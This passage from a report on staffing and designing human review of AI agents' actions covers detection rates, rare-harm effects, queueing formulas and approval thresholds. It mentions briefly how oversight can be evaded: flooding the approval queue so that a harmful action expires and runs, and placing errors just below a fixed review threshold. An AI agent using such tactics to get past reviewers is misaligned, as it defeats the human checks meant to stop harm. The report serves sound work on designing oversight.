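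Participants fixed 50% of silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 9% when a correct task came in between. The 9% is one success in 11 attempts by six people, so it is only weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Performance improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results, so practice and feedback can apparently outweigh fatigue over a short session. The tasks were small and the researchers had planted the defects, so the percentages may not apply to large programs.

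### What the approval screen shows

A reviewer can miss harm because the screen leaves out the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command, such as "python3 setup.py", but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases that ended in damage, so they do not measure how often such prompts mislead people.

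*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four screens experimentally. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

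Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, 960 in all, and half of the proposed actions were malicious. Each screen had 20 users.

| What the screen displayed | Harmful actions caught (d) | Harmless actions refused (e) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 39 s |
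| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, users of the last screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful actions than users of the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on several linked steps, users of both screens approved 7 of 30 malicious actions. False alarms also rose slightly with each change, so some of the gain in d may reflect greater suspicion. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

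Better screens also take longer to read. At the median times, one reviewer could judge about 220 actions an hour with the short description and about 108 with the screen organised around consequences. For held actions, the slower screen is worth the time because every harmful action that a reviewer approves will run. For sampled actions, the choice is less clear. Reviewers using the short description would catch about a fifth more harmful actions per hour because they would check twice as many actions. But they would keep missing harm that only the history reveals, however many actions they checked.

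### Why the results differ

| Study | What people were mainly doing | Share of cases that were harmful or defective | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding | One command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finishing programming tasks | A third had silent defects | 39% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising an assistant | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Looking for threats | 34% | About 67% |
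| Hossain and colleagues | Deciding on proposed actions | 50% | 45% to 76% |

Detection rates were lowest in studies where people were busy with another task, had no warning and saw only one dangerous command. Rates were generally higher where people's task was to judge the agent's actions and they saw harmful ones often. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

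Expertise clearly matters within Dissanayake and colleagues' study, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Yan's participants had no software background and still caught four times as large a share of harmful actions as Anthropic's testers. Their job was easier in one respect, because Yan described each action in plain language. People in all five studies may have been less careful because their mistakes had no real consequences. Higher stakes would probably help somewhat. In laboratory searches, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but that rarity had a stronger effect.

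### Rare harm

The biggest reason to doubt that the higher figures would hold in everyday work is that harmful actions are much rarer there. At the invented company, one action in 1,000 is harmful, compared with between one in three and one in two in the three studies with the highest values of d.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured the effect of rarity on visual search in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect also appears among trained radiologists and airport screeners. Data from an airport-screening game suggest that the effect gets much worse below 1%. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological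 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that their hit rate and false-alarm rate fall, and that they decide more quickly that no target is present. An experiment in which half the actions are harmful will therefore tend to overstate d and e for everyday review, and may also overstate review time.

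Older research on long watches, in which people wait for a brief signal, also found that observers miss rare events more often. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, by contrast, the image stays in view until the examiner moves on. Agent review is closer to screening, because the action stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. But the reviewer is usually reading text and judging what it means, rather than searching a crowded image for a gun. The rarity effect could therefore be much larger or smaller for agent actions, and none of the five agent studies varied how common harm was.

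Attention can drift in either kind of work. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches with common and rare targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Mitchell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both recommend rotating reviewers, but neither group tested this. A company could test it by spreading seeded actions evenly over each shift and comparing d in the first and last hours.

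### How often to place tests

Seeded tests make harmful actions seem more common to reviewers, which can change the share they catch, the very thing the tests are meant to measure. The invented company's reviewers check 360 randomly sampled actions a day, of which at most 0.36 are harmful on average. If one in every 100 is a test, they also see 3.6 tests a day, so harmful actions appear about eleven times as often as they occur.

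*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such tests on students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, each of two target letters appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary trials. Scattering 50 extra trials among them, all containing a target, raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection rose even when students received no feedback on the extra trials, which suggests that they searched better because targets seemed more common.

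Detection improved mostly for the kind of target shown in the extra trials. Detection of the letter that appeared in 80% of those trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the small rise for the other letter could have been chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. Adding test cases may also help less in realistic work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

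Frequent tests can make a company's measured d higher than its everyday value in two ways. If the company runs a burst of tests for a month and then stops, reviewers may slip back to a lower d that nobody is measuring. If the tests all resemble one another, reviewers may get better at those and no better at catching other harm. Running widely varied tests at a low, steady rate all year is safer. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss, because it improved performance overall. If reviewers get this feedback at a steady rate, their everyday d includes any improvement it produces, at least for the kinds of harm that the tests cover.

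Suppose the invented company's reviewers catch 193 of 385 tests, so d is 50%, give or take 5 points. To find out whether the tests are raising this figure, the company could cut them to one in 400 reviews. It would then need another 40 working days to collect 97 tests, enough for a margin of 10 points. The company would probably detect a fall from 50% to 30%, but not one from 50% to 45%.

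## Calculating how many reviewers are needed and how long agents wait

The invented company's five reviewers can finish 150 reviews an hour and receive 120 requests an hour, 75 for held actions and 45 for sampled ones. They have time to spare on average, but agents will still wait because requests arrive irregularly and some reviews take much longer than others.

### One reviewer

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer. It assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate λ, so the number in any hour follows the Poisson distribution. It also assumes that review times follow the exponential distribution, in which short reviews are more common than long ones. If the mean is two minutes, 39% of reviews finish within one minute and 8% take more than five.

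The backlog tends to grow even when utilisation ρ is exactly 1, because a reviewer who is idle for ten minutes cannot save that time for the next rush. The queue is stable, meaning that the average wait settles at a finite value, only when ρ is below 1.

Little's law connects the length of a stable queue with the time spent in it. If W is the average wait before a review starts, then

average number waiting = λ × W

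By Little's law, if 24 requests arrive per hour and each waits eight minutes on average, then an average of 3.2 requests are waiting at any time. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any spread of review times.

It also leads to a formula for W. Let s be the mean review time and R the average time left on a review in progress. With probability ρ, a new request finds the reviewer busy and waits R minutes for that review to end. It then waits for the λW requests ahead of it, at s minutes each:

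W = ρR + λWs

Since λs equals ρ, this rearranges to W = ρR / (1 − ρ). When review times are exponential, the expected time left is the same however long the review has already lasted, so R equals s and

W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × s

With two-minute reviews, the average wait is 8 minutes at 80% utilisation, 18 minutes at 90% and 98 minutes at 98%. Raising utilisation from 80% to 98% gives the reviewer less than a quarter more work but makes the wait twelve times as long.

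Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, in *Telephone Call Centers* (2003), plot waits against utilisation for 3,867 hours at a fairly small call centre. Individual hours vary widely, but average waits rise steeply near full utilisation, as queueing theory predicts. Requests from AI agents may fit the theory less well than phone calls do, because one agent can send ten requests in a minute.

### Long reviews and irregular arrivals

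How long agents wait depends on the spread of review times as well as the average. The usual measure of spread is the squared coefficient of variation, c², which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0 if all reviews take equally long and 1 if review times are exponentially distributed. Suppose 19 reviews in 20 take 65 seconds and the twentieth takes a little over 19 minutes. The mean is still two minutes, but c² is 4.

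A new request is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one, because long reviews fill more of the day. In this example, the average time left on a review in progress is five minutes, even though the average review takes only two. In general, R = s(1 + c²)/2. Putting this into the equation for W gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s:

W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c_s²) / 2 × s

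c_s² measures the variation in service times, which here are review times. When it is 4, waits are 2.5 times as long as with exponentially distributed review times, so waits of 8, 18 and 98 minutes become 20, 45 and 245. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be 4, 9 and 49 minutes.

Kingman's approximation (1961) extends the formula to arrivals that are more or less regular than the Poisson distribution:

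W ≈ ρ / (1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²) / 2 × s

Here c_a² is the squared coefficient of variation of the time between requests. It is 1 for Poisson arrivals and higher when requests come in bursts. If c_a² and c_s² are both 4, the wait at 80% utilisation is 32 minutes instead of 8. The approximation is most accurate close to full utilisation. A company can calculate both measures from the times in its review log.

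### Several reviewers

When several reviewers share one queue, a request waits only if all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of this. Let a = λ/μ, the average number of reviewers' worth of work that arrives. Then

C = [a^m / m! × 1/(1 − ρ)] / [Σ a^k / k! + a^m / m! × 1/(1 − ρ)]

In the sum from k = 0 to m − 1, each term is the relative weight of having k reviewers busy and nobody waiting. The term outside the sum is the combined weight of all situations in which every reviewer is busy.

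At the invented company, a is 120/30 = 4 and m is 5. The sum is 34.3 and the other term is 42.7, so C is 42.7/77.0, or 55%. The average wait, including requests that do not wait at all, is

W = C / (mμ − λ)

This is 0.55/30 of an hour, or 1.1 minutes. If each reviewer had a separate queue of 24 requests an hour, the average wait would be 8 minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while another had a backlog.

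The average hides the unlucky cases, so call centres often set a limit on the share of callers who wait longer than some time t. For Erlang C, that share is

P(wait > t) = C × e^(−(mμ − λ)t)

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Share waiting over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 1.1 minutes | 4.5% |
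| 6 | 67% | 28% | 17 seconds | 0.2% |
| 7 | 57% | 14% | 5 seconds | Under 0.01% |

The fifth reviewer makes the queue stable, and the sixth removes most of the remaining wait. A seventh would save each request only about 12 seconds on average. A company can set a limit on how long its agents wait and choose the smallest number of reviewers that meets it.

Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. A rule that Erlang knew in the 1920s sets the number of reviewers at a + β√a, where the constant β is larger if fewer requests should have to wait. The invented company has β = 0.5, since 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If its requests quadrupled, a would be 16 and the rule would give 18 reviewers, rather than the 20 from quadrupling the team. The chance of waiting would be almost unchanged, at 53%, and the average wait would fall to about 32 seconds. Gans and colleagues report tests in which the rule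 was rarely off by more than one person.

Gans and colleagues correct for uneven review times in small and medium-sized teams that are busy most of the time. They multiply the Erlang C wait by (1 + c_s²)/2, the same factor used for one reviewer.

| Utilisation | One reviewer, c_s² = 1 | One reviewer, c_s² = 4 | Five reviewers, c_s² = 1 | Five reviewers, c_s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 min | 20 min | 1.1 min | 2.8 min |
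| 90% | 18 min | 45 min | 3.1 min | 7.6 min |
| 98% | 98 min | 245 min | 19 min | 48 min |

Here, m is the number of people who are at their desks and available. Call centres therefore hire more people than the formula gives, to cover breaks, meetings, training and absence. If reviewers are available for 80% of their paid hours, keeping five available takes 6.25 full-time employees.

### Putting held actions first

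Because held actions are more urgent, the company can tell reviewers to take a sampled action only when no held action is waiting. If they finish whatever review they have started, the average waits are

W_held = W₀ / (1 − ρ_held)

W_sampled = W₀ / [(1 − ρ_held)(1 − ρ)]

W₀, the average time until a reviewer becomes free, is C/(mμ), or 13 seconds. Held actions alone use 75/150 of the team's capacity, so ρ_held is 50%. Held actions wait about 27 seconds and sampled actions about 2.2 minutes. The average across both is still 1.1 minutes, because priority reorders the reviews without changing the total work.

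According to Virtamo's lecture notes *Priority queues*, the formula extends to several servers only if all classes of work have exponential service times with the same mean. The company would break this condition if it gave held actions a more detailed screen that took longer to read. It could then use the formula for a first estimate and check that estimate with a simulation.

Priority also reduces the delay that high utilisation causes agents. Suppose that reviewers always had a sampled action to pick up when no held action was waiting, so that they were never idle. All five would be busy whenever a new held action arrived, but it would wait only 48 seconds on average. The company could check 600 sampled actions a day instead of 360, and each held action would wait an average of 21 seconds longer. However, the company stays at 80% utilisation because full utilisation would leave reviewers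 no pauses and the team no time for repairs or a busier day.

### Busy hours, bursts and nights

Erlang C applies to a queue with a constant average arrival rate, but demand usually changes during the day. Suppose the company receives 180 requests an hour for the first four hours and 60 an hour for the last four. The total is still 960 a day. With five reviewers throughout, the backlog reaches 120 requests after four hours, and a request that arrives then waits 48 minutes if reviewers take requests in order. The reviewers need another 80 minutes to clear the backlog.

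Call centres deal with this by forecasting demand for each half-hour and calculating the staff needed for each one separately. This works if demand is fairly steady within the half-hour and the queue settles quickly. With seven reviewers in the morning and three in the afternoon, the company would pay for the same 40 hours of work, and the average wait would be 1.2 minutes in the morning and 0.9 minutes in the afternoon.

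Nobody can schedule staff for a sudden burst. If an agent sends 30 requests at once while all five reviewers are free, five reviews start immediately and the last of the other 25 requests waits about ten minutes. Because new requests keep arriving at 120 an hour and the team finishes 150, the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour and takes about 50 minutes to clear. Limiting how many requests each agent can have in the queue would prevent much of this delay for other agents.

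Agents can also work while reviewers sleep. For periods when the queue never settles, a company can track the backlog directly. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) does this for each sprint, a fixed period of work in a software team:

new backlog = max(0, old backlog + requests received − requests resolved)

The same calculation works hour by hour. If the company's agents sent 15 held actions an hour during the 16 hours when nobody was on duty, 240 would be waiting in the morning. Even if reviewers postponed all sampled actions, the backlog would shrink by only 75 an hour, because 75 new held actions would arrive each hour, so clearing it would take more than three hours. One reviewer on duty at night would reduce the average wait to two minutes but would be idle half the time. At night, it may be cheaper to give agents work that needs no approval.

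*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows that when the work requiring review grows by a constant percentage each year, adding reviewers at a steady pace can only postpone overload. At 30% annual growth, the invented company would go from 80% to 100% utilisation in about ten months, and doubling the team would gain it another 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how much people submit, whereas a company can limit how many agents it runs and what they may request.

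In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) prove for a similar model that beyond a certain load, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing without limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the age of the approval queue. The age of the oldest waiting request is a better early warning than the average wait of completed reviews, because that average excludes requests still stuck in the queue.

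### Agents that stop while they wait

Erlang C assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue is. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that needs approval stops until it receives an answer, so it sends no further requests while it waits. Queueing theorists call this a finite-source queue, because a limited number of sources produce all the work.

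The correction is small for a large fleet with short waits. At the invented company, a held action takes about 2.4 minutes, including the review. By Little's law, 75 requests an hour at 2.4 minutes each means an average of three agents are stopped at any time. If the company has 100 agents, arrivals fall by about 3%.

For small or overloaded teams it can be large. Suppose that ten agents share one reviewer, and each works for 15 minutes on average before it needs approval. If they never stopped, they would send 40 requests an hour to someone who can handle 30, and the queue would grow forever. To find what happens when they do stop, let K be the number of agents and ν the rate at which each running agent sends requests. The probability that n agents are stopped is proportional to

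K! / (K − n)! × (ν/μ)^n

With K = 10, ν = 4 per hour and μ = 30 per hour, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and handles 27 requests an hour. The average wait is about 5 minutes, whereas the ordinary formula gives 18 minutes at the same utilisation. But on average 3.2 of the ten agents are stopped, so the company loses almost a third of their working time.

The log would record only those 27 requests an hour, which understates the demand. If the company added a second reviewer, agents would spend less time stopped and send about 34 an hour. A forecast should therefore use the request rate per running agent, not the total number of requests received.

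### Requests that expire

A request can also leave the queue without an answer. Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2002) point out in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* that Erlang C omits callers who hang up before anyone serves them, and they analyse a model in which the time callers are willing to wait is exponentially distributed. An agent's software can likewise set a deadline. Without one, agents may stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable, according to Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*.

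In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) uses Erlang C to test whether human approval of agent actions is fast enough. The test compares the average wait with how long someone has to undo the action before costs grow. If the wait is longer, the organisation must add reviewers, change what it sends them or block the action. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a decision, and the system refuses it if none arrives.

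Many requests can miss the deadline even when the average wait is within it. If the invented company received 144 requests an hour, its reviewers would be busy 96% of the time and the average wait would be 9 minutes. With a ten-minute limit, about a third of requests would wait too long if none expired. The company should therefore limit the share of requests that miss the deadline, and allow time for the review itself. For a held action, the deadline depends on how long the task can be delayed. The time available for undoing an action matters more for sampled actions, which have already run.

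Deadlines keep the queue from growing endlessly, but they do not let reviewers handle more requests. If 180 requests an hour reach a team that can handle 150, at least one in six must go unanswered. The average wait could still look acceptable, so the company also needs to report the share of requests that expired. Its software should remove expired requests immediately so that reviewers do not waste time on them.

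Whether the software allows or refuses expired requests affects safety. Suppose reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they see, and a third of held actions expire before review. If the software allows the expired actions, reviewers catch only a third of the harmful actions that were held. Someone who wanted a harmful action to pass could also fill the queue with harmless requests and wait for the action to expire. Besanson requires refusal because allowing actions when no reviewer is available removes the safeguard whenever the team is overloaded.

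Refusal may also lose the agent useful work, and if the agent immediately sends the request again, the queue gets no shorter. Refusal can even be dangerous when the action would stop harm, such as cancelling a leaked password. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, allows for such cases by having an organisation's policy define the safe default. AWS suggests passing an expired request to a second reviewer or a manager, or using a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. A second reviewer helps only if that person has time. For most held actions, refusal is the better default, because the company can retry a delayed task but may be unable to reverse a harmful one.

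### Missed errors that return as repairs

A team can reduce its average time per task and still make the queue longer. Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo show how in *Queue & AI*, which compares office tasks done by hand with tasks that an AI drafts and a person checks. Checking takes less time than doing the work, but when the person misses an error, the task may return as a long repair, and a few long jobs delay every task behind them.

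In their example, a manual task takes one hour on average and varies little, with a c_s² of 0.10. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour. In 15% of cases, an error escapes and adds about 2 hours 20 minutes of work on average. The AI-assisted task therefore takes 0.85 hours on average, 15% less than the manual one, but its c_s² is 1.25.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, manual | Average wait, AI-assisted |
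|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives these waits. Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, the occasional long repair adds more to the wait than the shorter average time saves. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to capacity that the time saved matters more.

When the manual team is already overloaded, AI assistance can make the queue stable only if checking and expected repairs together take less time than manual work, and if enough tasks use it. With 1.1 tasks arriving per hour, at least 61% would have to be AI-assisted. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a company can misjudge this if customers or other departments do the repairs, because the team's records will leave out those repairs.

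The numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a workplace. The model treats the team as one server and adds each repair to the original task's time, whereas real repairs may arrive days later and go to specialists. It also implies that reviewers under pressure will skip more of the low-risk checks, which worsens the effect of congestion on missed errors.

Approval of agent actions can have the same problem. Suppose that 2% of the invented company's 600 held actions a day are harmful and reviewers miss half of them. If the same five people spend an hour repairing each of the six they missed, their daily workload rises from 32 hours to 38, out of 40 available. Utilisation reaches 95%, and if all requests share one queue, the average wait rises from 1.1 minutes to about 24. A calculation that counted only review time would still give 1.1 minutes.

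Slower reviews can therefore save time overall. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the screen organised around consequences took 17 seconds longer to review than the short description, but detection was 76% instead of 45%. At the invented company, the same results would add 2.8 hours of reading a day and prevent 3.7 hours of repairs. If only 1% of held actions were harmful, the slower screen would prevent 1.9 hours of repairs, less than the reading time it added. The company might still choose it, because harmful actions can do damage beyond the staff time needed for repairs.

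## Choosing which actions wait for approval

The invented company's reviewers can handle 600 held actions a day, so the company has to decide which ones to hold. Holding an action makes sense if the harm that a review is likely to prevent is worth more than the reviewer's time. Let π be the probability, estimated before the action runs, that it is harmful. Let L be the cost if it is, d the detection probability and k the cost of one review. The company should hold the action if

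π × d × L > k

Suppose that 7,200 of the company's actions leave the sandbox each day, that they fall into four kinds, and that reviewers catch half of the harmful ones they see.

| Kind of action | Number per day | Chance of harm π | Cost of harm L | Harm prevented per review, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending files outside the company | 300 | 0.001% | $5 million | $25 |
| Deleting rows from a live database | 100 | 5% | $500 | $12.50 |
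| Installing outside software | 2,000 | 0.5% | $500 | $1.25 |
| Overwriting files that have a backup | 4,800 | 1% | $50 | $0.25 |

At a wage of $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1. If the company used that cost for k, it would hold every action except file overwrites, or 2,400 actions a day, but the team has time to review only 600. It should review all the outgoing files and database deletions and spend the remaining 200 reviews on software installations. Any other review would then displace the review of an installation, which prevents $1.25 of harm on average. The company should therefore set k to $1.25, which economists call the shadow price of a review.

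Outgoing files rank first even though they are the least likely to be harmful. Their ranking depends on an estimated leak rate that the company can hardly check, because at 0.001% it would see one leak about every 333 working days. This is another reason to hold or block all outgoing files, whatever the estimate.

### Why the threshold rises under load

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold for π when reviewers can choose how long to look. In their model, r hours of review reduce the probability that an error remains from π to πe^(−κr). The constant κ measures the reviewer's skill, and a higher κ means that each hour removes more of the remaining risk. K is the loss if an error gets through, and θ is the cost of using an hour of the reviewer's time. The reviewer chooses r to make the total cost as small as possible:

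θr + Kπe^(−κr)

At the very start of a review, each hour of work would reduce the expected loss by κKπ and cost θ. Reviewing is worth starting only if κKπ is greater than θ, so the threshold is

π* = θ / (κK)

Later minutes are less productive because less risk remains. If a review is not worth starting, it never becomes worthwhile. Above the threshold, the best review time is

r = (1/κ) × ln(π/π*)

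If a two-minute review catches half of all errors, κ is 20.8 per hour. If θ is $30 an hour and K is $500, π* is 0.29%. An action with twice that risk warrants two minutes of review, and one with a 5% risk warrants about eight.

A wage is a poor measure of θ, though, because the company pays its reviewers whether or not they are busy. The main effect of an extra minute of review is to delay everything behind it in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate this delay from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. The delay is inversely proportional to (1 − ρ)², so raising utilisation from 80% to 90% makes it at least four times as long.

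The same thing happens with the invented company's five reviewers. The table's calculations use the Erlang C formula to find the total waiting time that one more request adds, including its own wait. They assume that an hour of waiting costs $30 and that reviewers catch half of the harmful actions.

| Utilisation | Waiting added by one more request | Cost of that waiting | Threshold π for a $500 harm |
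|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 minutes | $0.67 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 8.6 minutes | $4.30 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 39 minutes | $19 | 8% |
| 98% | 17 hours | $500 | None |

At 80% utilisation, the extra request waits only about a minute, and the rest of the delay it causes falls on other requests. At 98%, reviewing an action that is certain to be harmful prevents $250 of harm on average but causes $500 of delay. That is a reason to add reviewers or slow the agents down, not to let harmful actions run. The true thresholds would be somewhat lower, because the table uses the same cost of waiting for every action, while sampled actions cost less to delay than held ones.

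Bartolucci and Vivo find that the threshold for review can rise when risky work becomes more common. In their example, a shift towards riskier drafts raises it from 10.6% to 32.9%, because risky drafts take longer to check and the queue grows. A draft with a 25% chance of containing an error would be reviewed before the shift but not after it. The reviewers in this model skip such drafts to minimise the total loss from errors and delay, not because they are tired or careless. Telling them to be more careful would not help unless the company also reduced the load or gave errors more weight.

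The formula also has to account for harm that reviewers cannot detect however long they look. If they cannot detect half the harm, the threshold doubles. Bartolucci and Vivo add that an attacker who learns a fixed threshold can place errors just below it, and they suggest making some checks random.

### Adjusting the threshold to the queue and to the automated reviewer

Thodoris Lykouris and Wentao Weng built an earlier model of this kind for social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly send a post to a person when its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng's model instead compares the expected loss from relying on the software's guess, for as long as people might view the post, with the delay that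 one more review would cause. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The platform sends the post to a person if the expected loss, suitably weighted, is larger.

This rule favours posts that the software is likely to misjudge over those that look most harmful. If the software is nearly certain that a post is harmful, it can remove the post without help. Similarly, an automated reviewer can block an agent's action that is almost certainly harmful.

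In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software learns from reviewers' decisions, but those decisions arrive late and cover only the posts it sends for review, so its mistakes about other posts can go uncorrected. They reserve a little review time for posts the software can learn from, with at most one such post in the queue at a time. A harmful post can do damage while it waits for review, whereas an agent's held action does nothing until someone approves it.

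Wang and Rachev add the possibility that the automated system becomes less reliable. For agents, this might happen after a model update or when attackers find a new trick. In their model, each request arrives with a risk score, and software decides at once whether to settle it automatically or send it to a person. The best policy is to send it to a person if

expected cost of an automated decision ≥ fee for a review + shadow price

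Here the shadow price is the amount that one more request in the queue adds to expected future costs. Wang and Rachev prove that this price never falls as the queue grows, so the threshold for human review rises or stays the same.

When the automated system becomes less reliable, each automated decision becomes riskier, which is a reason to hold more actions. But the company can also expect more actions to need review soon, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and is a reason to hold fewer. To prove that the threshold falls, Wang and Rachev have to assume that the added risk outweighs the added congestion, which they consider typical when a missed error is far worse than a delay.

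No choice of threshold can make up for having too few reviewers. Suppose the company has a safety rule that the automated reviewer may not decide alone above some level of risk. People must then review a minimum number of actions, which rises when the automated reviewer is unreliable. If the long-run average of that minimum exceeds mμ, the most the team can handle, every policy either breaks the safety rule or lets the queue grow without limit.

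Suppose the rule requires 600 reviews on a normal day and 2,400 on a bad one. The company's team can finish 1,200 a day if it never pauses and checks no sampled actions. The team can keep up in the long run only if fewer than one day in three is bad. Even then, each bad day leaves 1,200 actions waiting, which take two normal days to clear. The theorem guarantees that the queue is finite but not that it is short, so some agents could be stopped for two days.

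Wang and Rachev also simulated their policy against a fixed threshold and reported a 55% lower cost, but the comparison is weak evidence for the value of a changing threshold. The fixed threshold sent so few tasks to people that, on average, only 0.22 were waiting or under review, with five reviewers available. By the paper's cost formulas, a lower fixed threshold that kept the reviewers about two-thirds busy would have had a cost of about 24 per minute, compared with 58 for the one they tested and 26 for their policy. A well-chosen fixed threshold may therefore be good enough when load is steady. A changing threshold is easier to justify when load or reliability varies a lot during the day.

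Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Because real reviewers do make mistakes, the company might miss its safety target even when there is no queue.

### When holding more actions catches less harm

The detection probability may depend on how many actions the company holds. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C actions. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A language model gives each of Turan's 125 hand-labelled actions a risk score, and the simulation holds every action that scores above a threshold.

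| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Share held at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that pass at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that pass when everything is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three levels of C, holding every action was worse than holding only some. When Turan ignored fatigue and used the same scores, the best policy was to hold almost everything. The recommendation therefore depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The percentages also come from an unusual workload, in which Turan labeled two-thirds of the actions dangerous.

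The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In this model, reviewing a routine action does harm by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If reviewers could start with the riskiest actions, adding routine ones at the end would not affect the reviews they had already done. A team checking yesterday's log can use this order, but a team deciding on held actions mostly cannot, because agents are waiting.

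The invented company's reviewers each complete 192 reviews a day. On Turan's curve with C at 25, they would catch an average of 39% of harmful actions over the day, but only 20% from the 65th review onwards. Real reviewers take breaks and recover, so the drop is probably less severe.

If an approval threshold produces too many prompts, users can also respond by switching them off, and the threshold then protects nothing. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. These figures do not show how many of those users would have kept the prompts on if there had been fewer.

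### An automated check before the human one

A company might try to reduce its reviewers' load by having software screen the work first. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model a workflow in which a person must approve every agent output before release. An automated reviewer can check an output first and send it back to the agent if it looks wrong. The automated reviewer can mistakenly pass a bad output, which a person still has to deal with, or reject a good one, which an agent then has to redo unnecessarily.

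Suppose that 20% of outputs are wrong, and that the automated reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Of every 100 outputs, it passes 76 to people, and 72 of those are correct. Screening saves human time, because 100 human reviews now complete about 95 tasks instead of 80. But it uses more agent time per completed task, because 100 agent outputs now lead to only 72 completed tasks instead of 80.

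Lin and Zhang prove that the best amount of screening depends on which of the two is scarce. The table applies their formulas to the same example, in which agents can produce 100 outputs an hour and an automated reviewer can check 50.

| Outputs people can review per hour | Best use of the automated reviewer |
|---|---|
| Up to 38 | Screen every output |
| 38 to 88 | Screen 50 an hour and send the others directly to people |
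| 88 to 100 | Screen fewer than 50 an hour, even though it has time for more |
| 100 or more | Do not use it |

If people can review 94 outputs an hour, the best policy is to screen 25, which completes 78 tasks an hour. Screening 50 completes only 76, because the additional false rejections take up agents' time. With no screening, the total is 75.

The model assumes that agents always have more work waiting and that people make no mistakes, and it counts finished tasks rather than harm. Its main lesson for agent actions is that screening out errors removes few reviews when the error rate is much lower. If 2% of held actions are harmful, even a perfect screen would remove only 2% of the reviews. An automated reviewer can reduce the load substantially only if it may approve actions without asking a person. The harm that gets through then depends on how often the automated reviewer is wrong.

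### How accurate automated reviewers are

Published miss rates for automated reviewers range from under 1% to 81%.

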